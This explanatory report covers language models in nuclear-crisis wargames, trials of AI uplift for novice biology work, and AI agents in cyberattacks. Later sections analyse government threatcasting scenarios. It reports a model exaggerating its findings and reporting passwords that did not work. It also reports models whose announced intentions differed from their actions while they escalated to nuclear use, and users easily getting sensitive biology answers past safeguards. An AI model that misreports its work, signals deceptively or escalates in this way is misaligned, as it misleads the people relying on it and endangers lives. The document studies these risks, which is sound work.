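Better software could also help an officer who knew less than Petrov did, by pointing out that the radar has detected nothing and that five missiles do not fit any expected attack. Petrov thought that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack. A safeguard that depends on who is working that night is not very good, and the crew of Vincennes showed that people can also convince themselves that they are under attack. The officer needs to see each sensor's reading separately, know how the system has failed before, and have time to wait for the radar.

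### The first wargames with language models

Researchers have studied the advice that AI might give in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play all eight countries in each simulation, which covered 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases as far as nuclear use.

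*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts responded to a simulated US-China crisis near Taiwan, in which an AI-enabled American weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in 80 games per set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. It also made no significant difference whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how a particular leader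 will behave.

These models are now obsolete, so the studies are mostly useful for their designs and for comparison with later results.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers and moved simultaneously. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%.

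The share of its games in which each model reached a given level was:

| Level reached | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Tactical use or higher | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The figures for tactical use may be too high because they appear to count every action above a certain point on the scale, including threats of a strategic strike that involve no use of a weapon. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons.

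GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. Against the other models, it was mostly restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. In two of the deadline games, opponents relied on its earlier restraint and predicted a milder move just before it made an extreme one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, testing a model only in scenarios without a deadline could give a false impression of how cautious it is.

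Payne also built in accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more forceful one. Only the model whose action was replaced knew that the move was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen an extreme action each time. Threats were not very effective, and opponents reduced their level of force only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move.

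*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Across the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening nuclear use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

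The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

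Payne's 95% and Jensen and colleagues' 2% are further apart than they need to be, because one is a rate per game and the other a rate per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives the two players 32 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

A rate that looks reassuring for a single answer can be alarming over a whole crisis.

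Neither study included human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of American graduate students in simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire simulation, where it was highest, had only one round. Both the students and the models escalated, choosing more severe actions in the second round.

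### Why the games may not predict real staffs

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. Given these rules, it is not very surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. A real president might give up a disputed border region to avoid a nuclear war and think the trade worthwhile.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got quite different results from a game in which models wrote their own moves and set their own goals. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute kept finding ways to defuse the crisis, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether escalation comes from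 the models or the games. Still, a real staff usually has an objective, so the version in which the models used nuclear weapons may be the more relevant one.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models fail to de-escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to accept a defeat. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a war. That seems right, but a model's tendencies still matter if officers use it for advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos but that models already shape strategists' discussions.

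Small changes in set-up can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where only the language of the prompt changed, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A military system with its own instructions and documents might behave differently from the models in either case.

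Real staffs also have lawyers, rivalries, allies to consult and superiors who reject advice. After a NATO wargame about the Arctic in which AI played the adversary, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) called for future systems to represent leadership dynamics and institutional constraints. To learn how AI advice affects decisions, researchers would need to give a language model to a randomly chosen half of a group of experienced teams and compare the two halves. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related experiment from 2023, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a crisis with different amounts of information about a rival's AI. The same design could also test the effect of a player's own AI.

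### The case that better warning calms a crisis

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 12 minutes to analyse the warning and brief the president, and carrying out an order takes another 5. That leaves the president 13 minutes to decide. If software cuts the staff work to 4 minutes, the president has 21, which might be enough for a second sensor to show that the alarm is false.

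Better information can also remove a reason for fear. In 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many US officials had believed. Leaders who can see that no attack is coming, or who trust that their forces would survive one, have less need to act first. Watson accepts that AI may make forces more likely to survive an attack, but expects the same systems to increase the pressure to strike early.

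Some evidence suggests that users can make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a version of the eight-country game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% over ten runs, and nuclear actions disappeared. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

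One small model is not enough evidence for that conclusion. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so its results don't show whether restraint was wise or a country gave in too easily. A staff that wants aggressive options can also prompt the model differently.

The argument about time is stronger, but it depends on who uses the minutes that software saves. If commanders use them to prepare a strike sooner, the other side will see the preparations and have less time to respond. Requiring leaders to wait for confirmation from a second, independent sensor would preserve some of the saved time, but they would find the rule hard to follow if they believed their missiles were about to be destroyed.

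### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, all except North Korea and Israel.

The Shenzhen talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 may have gone further, producing an agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions far beyond nuclear launch. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report that the US treasury secretary presented the agreement as a major achievement of the trip. However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump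 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

Without a text, it is unclear what "involved" means. The word covers both an officer who approves a target every seventeen seconds and a president who spends an hour questioning the evidence. Neither government can easily inspect the other's command systems to check how people are involved. The 2024 commitment is clearer but covers only the final decision, so a leader could honour it and still order a launch because of a false alarm that software had made look certain.

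A way to explain accidents might help more in an actual crisis. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September 2026. If one side's software moved a missile battery by mistake, that side could use such a channel to tell the other. A government planning an attack might send the same message, so the explanation would be more believable if the battery also moved back.

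## What attackers gain from working with AI

A criminal using a chatbot and an intelligence service whose AI agents break into foreign networks are both human-machine teams, and they have the same weaknesses as other such teams. A novice in a laboratory may follow a model's wrong advice, and a hacker may waste a day trying a false password from an AI agent. To judge the threat, an assessor therefore needs to know how much better attackers do with AI than without it, which can differ a lot from the extent of the AI's knowledge.

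### Measuring uplift

Assessors call this advantage uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with ordinary resources

If 30 of 100 people complete a task with AI and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often give the ratio instead, which is 1.5 here. The two can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 is a fourfold increase but an uplift of only 0.3 points. (If the task is making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, 0.3 points may still be far too many.)

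The result depends heavily on who takes part. Novices have the most to learn from a model but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that specialists at a meeting on AI and biology described two separate dangers. General-purpose language models may help a wider range of people, while specialised biological design tools may let sophisticated actors do more than they could before. A trial with novices can measure only the first danger.

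Researchers also have to choose the tasks, the model and the time allowed. An afternoon of written questions tests something different from two months of laboratory work, and a model with its safety filters on may refuse to help.

The choice of control group matters just as much because it sets the baseline. AI will look more impressive if the control group has only a textbook than if it has a search engine, instructional videos and old forum posts. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so researchers have to block those answers to get a control group without AI. Real attackers face no such block, and AI is already an ordinary resource for them. Comparing a new model with last year's may therefore be a more useful way to measure what they gain.

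### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless.

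Participants worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. They received a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

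The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with AI and five without it did so.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring out liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
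| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But there were several tasks and two ways of counting participants, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

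People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the early ones, so a good start in one task can put the AI group ahead on several steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

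### Effects the trial could have missed

AI could have affected the success rate even though the difference was not statistically significant. The interval for the core tasks runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. A 7-point gain from 6.6% would roughly double the success rate.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, much higher rates than they observed. With only five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 13, or roughly one person in six, for the difference to be statistically significant.

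They also calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. It would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. In terms of success rates:

| True success rate with AI | Chance that the trial misses the effect |
|---|---|
| 12.3% (odds doubled) | 64% |
| 17.4% (odds tripled) | 27% |

The trial is therefore decent evidence against the very large effect its designers expected, but weak evidence against a doubling. Trials like this can't reliably detect smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group. Yet if 1,000 people were trying to make a weapon, that increase would mean ten more successes.

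The trial also did not require participants to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would face these obstacles too, so success rates would be lower. The effect on uplift is less clear, since AI might help more with planning and purchasing than with handling cells.

### Wrong advice from older models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many had failed because the models gave them wrong advice. A popular explanation for the result is instead tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing something and find hard to put into words. That explanation fits the fact that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

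In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing any work by hand, a step that requires only a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but just 12 finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. A reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%.

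That figure probably overstates novices' skill a little, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. It also covers only people with AI, so it can't show uplift without the same figure for the control group. Still, it weakens the idea that poor manual skill will stop most amateurs. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard.

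The novices could not catch the models' errors because they did not know what a right answer looked like, a problem also seen in the targeting cell. Using the models more did not make them noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The models have since improved a great deal. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions much better. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold between the end of the trial and December 2026. Progress on software tasks may not carry over to biology, but the trial's result should not be used to reassure anyone about current models.

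### Larger gains on a screen

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect with models of the same generation. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI.

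Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The AI models often did better alone than the novices did using them. Under the earlier formula for team errors, this means the novices either overturned more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones, or asked the question badly and never saw the model's best answer. Testing the model alone would therefore overstate what a novice can do with it.

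Both studies used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. A correct answer completes an on-screen task, but in a laboratory the person only learns from it what to try next and can still contaminate the cells.

### The 2024 warning about weapons of mass destruction

The US Department of Homeland Security had to assess the danger before either study existed. An October 2023 executive order required it to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It sent the report to the White House in April 2024 and published it that June.

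Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the Department of Homeland Security's central warning, that wide access to AI may create new risks from "malign actors’ enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". The department saw laboratory access as a remaining hurdle. But according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department warned that cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. It recommended more oversight of these labs and keeping sensitive data out of the public material that developers use to train models.

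The report was more measured than some headlines about it. Axios' *DHS* (2024) notes that the report described some chemical and biological models of the time as having high failure rates and producing invented results. The department expected these models to become more accurate with further development.

The report relied mostly on consultation. In FedScoop's *DHS official*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote it, says her staff spoke to the major AI developers, academics and think tanks. The Energy Department and people who evaluate models also contributed. The office left nuclear threats to a separate classified report. Callahan repeated a comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder, and said the help was then "mostly on the computer". She estimated that the risk of this help carrying over into real life was three to five years away.

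Consulting experts is a reasonable way to find out what might go wrong, but it produces poor estimates of uplift. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high, and the predicted 15-point uplift did not appear.

Callahan's distinction between the computer and real life has held up better, as it matches the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found in on-screen tasks and the lack of a clear gain in the laboratory. However, her period of three to five years does not begin until 2027. Cloud labs, which neither study tested, could also make the distinction less useful, because a customer who sends instructions to a remote laboratory does not need manual skill.

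### How much of a cyberattack people still do

Cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself. A person was still closely involved in the extortion operation that Gabbard described to the Senate. In August 2025, Anthropic described what seems to be the same operation, in which a criminal used its model Claude against at least 17 organisations. The criminal directed the attack, while Claude helped break into networks, sort stolen files and write ransom demands. This let one person do work that had previously taken a small group.

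People did less of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected the following month and attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People picked the targets and approved a handful of important steps in each attack. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

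Google's security researchers have also found malicious programs that use a language model while they run, to write new commands or disguise their own code. These programs don't need constant supervision, but a person still wrote them and decided where to release them.

If people do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. This is a rough guide because Anthropic's percentage covers tactical work but not planning, and the remaining human tasks may be the slowest. The usual definition of uplift fits cyberattacks badly because a group can break into more networks even as its success rate falls. Suppose a group attacks 3 organisations by hand, with a 30% chance of success against each, and so expects about one success. With agents, it attacks 30 organisations with a 10% chance against each and expects three.

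A better measure for attacks that criminals can repeat cheaply is the expected cost of one success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In a hypothetical example, a skilled person's attempt at an attack costs $5,000 and works half the time, while an AI agent's attempt costs $20 and works 2% of the time. The average cost per success is $10,000 for the person and $1,000 for the agent. A test that reported only the 2% success rate would make the agent look harmless.

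AI lets one person running an influence campaign pose as many different people and write in many languages, so the campaign can produce more posts. The number of posts is a poor measure of success, because readers may not believe them. An assessor would need to know how far the posts spread and whether they changed readers' minds.

### Why attackers may keep or drop the person

Attackers have good reasons to remove people where they can. AI agents can work through the night, and many copies can work at once. Spying on a foreign network often means keeping hidden access to it for months, which takes skilled labour that even large intelligence services lack. Every message between an operator and a compromised computer also gives defenders a chance to notice and trace the intrusion, and an agent that needs no instructions would send fewer of them.

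Reliability is one of the main reasons for an attacker to keep a person involved. METR found that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete software tasks that take a professional about six and a half hours, but only half the time. It reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a professional 55 minutes or less. Suppose that an attack has ten steps and a failure at any of them exposes the attacker. If the agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a person checks the agent's plans and raises its success rate to 95% per step, the attack works about 60% of the time. The person adds much less if a failed step has no consequences and the agent can try again.

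People also help attackers with practical tasks. In tests, agents could rent computers from cloud companies but failed the identity checks those companies use. An attacker who doesn't want to depend on an AI company, which can close an account, may need dozens of expensive chips to run a capable model, and someone has to obtain them.

Governments also have reason to be cautious because an attack can spread beyond its target. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya damaged companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. It was much simpler than an AI agent and could not choose new targets or change its methods. A state that releases a more capable program without a way to stop it could hit its own hospitals, or an adversary's nuclear command systems during a crisis. Criminals have less to lose from such accidents, and a state's contractors may be less careful than its own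 officers.

Attackers would likely leave searching and routine break-ins to agents and keep people for choosing targets, handling money and deciding when to do visible damage. How long this lasts depends partly on how soon agents can manage long operations alone. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models in 2025 succeeded half the time at cyber tasks that take an expert about 80 minutes, and that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. If that trend continued, agents would reach tasks that take a working month (about 192 hours) in about 2030, after a little over seven doublings. Extrapolating METR's figures for software tasks gives late 2028. Neither trend is certain to continue, and official forecasts of the cyber threat also have to account for how quickly defenders adopt the same tools.

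### Trials, model tests and real cases

Testing a model by itself is the fastest way to get evidence, and a company can do it before releasing the model. But these tests leave out the person using the model, so they can overestimate or underestimate what an attacker could do with it. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues achieved less with the models than the models could alone. A skilled hacker who gives a model better tools and thousands of attempts may achieve more with it than the test showed.

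Trials test people working with AI, but they take a long time. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 but didn't publish it until February 2026, when newer models were available. Trials also have to use harmless substitutes and willing volunteers. Someone who answers an advertisement for paid laboratory work may give up sooner than someone who has spent years planning an attack, and will have less money to spend on help.

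Real attacks have no control group. Anthropic can estimate how much of the espionage campaign its model carried out, but not how many networks the same hackers would have entered without it. A company also sees only its own users, and a developer has no record of people who run its freely downloadable model on their own computers. The most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in any report. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

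Intent can also be hard to establish, because a scientist may ask the same question for a vaccine as for a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. The cases show that some of the people assessors worry about already have training, and trials with novices exclude such people by design.

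Assessors could use known cases to choose which tasks and people to study, and cheap tests to judge when a new model is different enough to justify another trial. Before starting a trial, they should decide how much uplift would be worth acting on. If a government would restrict a model that doubled the odds of success, it needs a trial large enough to detect a doubling. The trial in Cambridge would have missed a doubling about two times in three.

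## The threat scenarios in government reports and how they are built

Trials and model tests can measure a danger only after somebody has thought of it. Governments write scenarios to think of new dangers. A scenario describes a course of events to examine a risk, without predicting that the events will happen. Even if no enemy ever jams its radios, a drone unit that works through a story about jamming might notice that nobody has decided what the drones should do when they lose contact.

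CISA's *Secure Tomorrow Series Scenario Workshop Facilitator Guide* (2024) defines a scenario as "a story with plausible cause and effect linkages" between the present and some future condition. Those links make a story easy to follow, which people tend to mistake for a sign that it is likely.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professional forecasters can judge an event more likely when the scenario includes a cause for it. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high. It should have been no higher, because every case of an invasion plus a suspension is also a case of a suspension.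 The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for a break in relations that they otherwise found hard to imagine.

Every detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less likely. Suppose a story needs six things to happen, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

A less dramatic version that needs only three of the six steps would have a 12.5% chance of happening. A planner may still learn more from the longer version, because it shows where a defender could interrupt the sequence. It would be a mistake, though, to think the longer version will probably happen.

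### Threatcasting, step by step

*Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) describes a method that the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University use to imagine threats ten years ahead. The horizon is ten years because that is longer than most political administrations, executive appointments and current projects last, so participants worry less about what their present bosses want. It is also close enough that the stories need not be pure science fiction.

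Their worked example comes from a 2017 workshop in Arizona with 47 participants from government, the armed forces, companies, nonprofits and universities.

In the first phase, research synthesis, participants heard from six specialists on subjects such as how to question an AI system and how to build one without losing control of it. Groups of three or four then picked out the points that seemed to matter for the future, noted whether each was good or bad, and suggested what to do about it. The groups collected 90 points, 10 to 20 from each specialist.

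In the second phase, each group rolled dice to choose one point per specialist and built a story around the results. The dice stop people from choosing only the points that fit a future they already have in mind. The number of possible combinations was:

19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20 = 9,405,000

Groups usually go through the exercise three or four times, so a workshop of this size would produce perhaps 40 to 60 stories. That is a tiny sample of the possibilities, even if the 90 points were the right ones.

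One group rolled the following six points:

- AI is another expression of what it means to be human.
- An unregulated race to build the first super-AI is under way.
- Defense Department staff with security clearances are in growing danger from adversaries.
- Organisations must rethink how they model economic risk.
- The next generation of AI will teach itself, and its systems will reach a kind of "singularity" together.
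- Some people will reject AI and digital life altogether.

From these the group invented Gill, a technology billionaire whose American researchers are building an AI to distribute electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend runs a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country and persuades Gill to move the team there, with generous government support. The AI comes online in 2027. The team soon learns that the friend has been passing it to the government, which is using it to direct a robot army against a neighbour's infrastructure, above all the urban power grid. The researchers, now in danger themselves, ask the United States for help while their hosts invade a second neighbour. (The people who reject digital life seem to have dropped out of the story along the way.)

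The group then went through the same events from the attacker's side and asked what obstacles the attacker faced. The government lacked expertise in AI and robotics, which is why it needed Gill's team. It also needed a manufacturer that would build the robots without arousing suspicion. This step is probably the most useful in the method, since a defender could intervene at each obstacle. A moderator, usually a trained futurist, goes from group to group challenging anything that seems implausible.

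In the third phase, the group worked backwards from 2027 to the present, looking for "gates" and "flags". A gate is an action that defenders can take. A flag is an irreversible event outside their control that makes the imagined future more likely.

Gill's group proposed three gates: governments should find out which AI research has military uses and warn the researchers, countries should secure their infrastructure and build in backups, and AI research should become an open effort that belongs to no single nation or company. Vanatta and Johnson call the third gate aspirational. It also fits the story badly, because the government that lured Gill's team abroad to get the team's AI could have downloaded the results if the research had been open.

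The flags were growing economic incentives to develop AI, private companies becoming as capable as states at cyber and space operations, and a host country with plenty of money but little technology or regional influence. None of these happens on a specific date. The first was already true in 2017, so anyone watching for it would have had to issue a warning as soon as the workshop ended.

In the fourth phase, after the participants had gone home, four researchers worked separately for 30 days to analyse all the stories, so that no dominant personality could sway the rest. They then met for a day to group their findings, and took another 60 days to research and write them up. They settled on the three "most interesting" threats and a few broader themes. The method has no step for estimating likelihood or harm, so the chosen threats may be neither likely nor especially harmful.

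According to Vanatta and Johnson, no single future is correct, and the value lies in patterns across the whole pool. But how often a theme appears partly depends on the choice of speakers. If one of six talks is about losing control of AI, every group must use a point from that talk, so loss of control will appear in many of the stories.

### *A Widening Attack Plain*, ten years on

The Army Cyber Institute held an earlier threatcasting workshop at West Point in August 2016, where 25 people spent two days imagining the threats of 2026. That year has now arrived, which gives us a rare chance to compare official scenarios with what happened.

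Johnson's *A Widening Attack Plain* lists a New York police officer, an internet pioneer and a writer of X-Men comics among the 25 participants, but 13 of the 25 came from the Army Cyber Institute itself. Seven teams wrote fourteen futures. The institute's announcement of the results, *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017), describes these futures as "based on facts and modeled by professionals".

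The most elaborate scenario takes place in 2025. Terrorists backed by a fictional country learn that two of the three radiation scanners at a Brooklyn port have failed. They take control of millions of smart refrigerators and make them order milk. The automated delivery system sends its trucks to fill these profitable orders and postpones less urgent deliveries, including the spare parts for the scanners. The port resorts to random manual checks, and a container with a dirty bomb gets through. In another scenario, home robots meant to relieve pain begin to cause it because someone tampered with a chip during manufacture. In a third, terrorists disable internet routers across the United States and set off three bombs during the Los Angeles Olympics.

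Johnson drew two main threats from all fourteen. The first is a "war on reality", in which attackers feed false data to automated systems and use AI as a weapon. The second is that "efficiency is easy to hack", because an attacker who knows what a system is designed to maximise can use that goal to attack it. Johnson also expected more blended attacks, which begin on a computer and spread to people's social lives or machinery, or lead to physical violence.

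| Claim from the workshop | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will feed false data to automated systems | False satellite signals have given ships and airliners wrong positions | Hit |
| Attackers will use AI | AI agents did most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign | Hit |
| Everyone will be able to hack, with very little expertise | One criminal with a chatbot attacked 17 organisations, but skill still helps a great deal | Partial hit |
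| Attackers will exploit what efficient systems maximise | Common on social media, but not in the big attacks on supply chains | Partial hit |
| States will blend digital and physical attacks | Russia disabled satellite modems just before invading Ukraine | Hit |
| Terrorists will do so too, with mass casualties | No publicly known case | Miss |
| Attackers will work together in "dramatically different ways" | No measure of what counts as different | Too vague |
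| Intent will become harder to read from actions | No measure | Too vague |

The correct predictions were not very daring, and someone who had predicted more of what was already happening would have done about as well. Johnson's example of weaponised data is from 2013, when hackers posted a false report of an attack on the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account and share prices briefly fell by about 1%. Hackers had already cut power in Ukraine in December 2015. Even the claim about AI had a precedent, because in the same month as the workshop a Pentagon research agency held a contest in which programs attacked and defended computers without human help.

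The claim that "efficiency is easy to hack" is more original and harder to judge. Influence campaigns do exploit recommendation software by posting whatever it tends to promote. But when the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it stopped work at terminals around the world by wrecking computers, not by tricking a scheduling program. One of those terminals was in the same port complex as the Brooklyn docks in the story. If the claim means only that lean systems without backups break easily, NotPetya fits it, but so would almost any large disruption.

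The participants seem to have taken both positions on whether the balance between attack and defence will change. Johnson writes that "everyone can hack" in the new future, yet the participants' notes expect the current balance to hold. They asked in brackets whether this was a good assumption, which was honest but means either outcome could count as a success.

The vivid details did worse than the general claims, as would be expected, since each added detail makes a scenario less likely. The milk story treats autonomous trucks as common in 2025, when the first driverless trucks were only starting to carry commercial freight on a highway in Texas. The Olympic story correctly places the Games of the 34th Olympiad in Los Angeles, which the Olympic committee did not choose as host until September 2017. That was a lucky guess and is not evidence for the story's claims about bombs. The rest of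 the story falls outside the ten-year period because the Games are in 2028.

The pain robots partly resemble the pagers and radios that Israel secretly packed with explosives, which killed dozens of people in Lebanon in 2024. In both cases, someone tampered with a device before the user received it. But the Israeli operation needed no AI, and its intended victims were members of an armed group.

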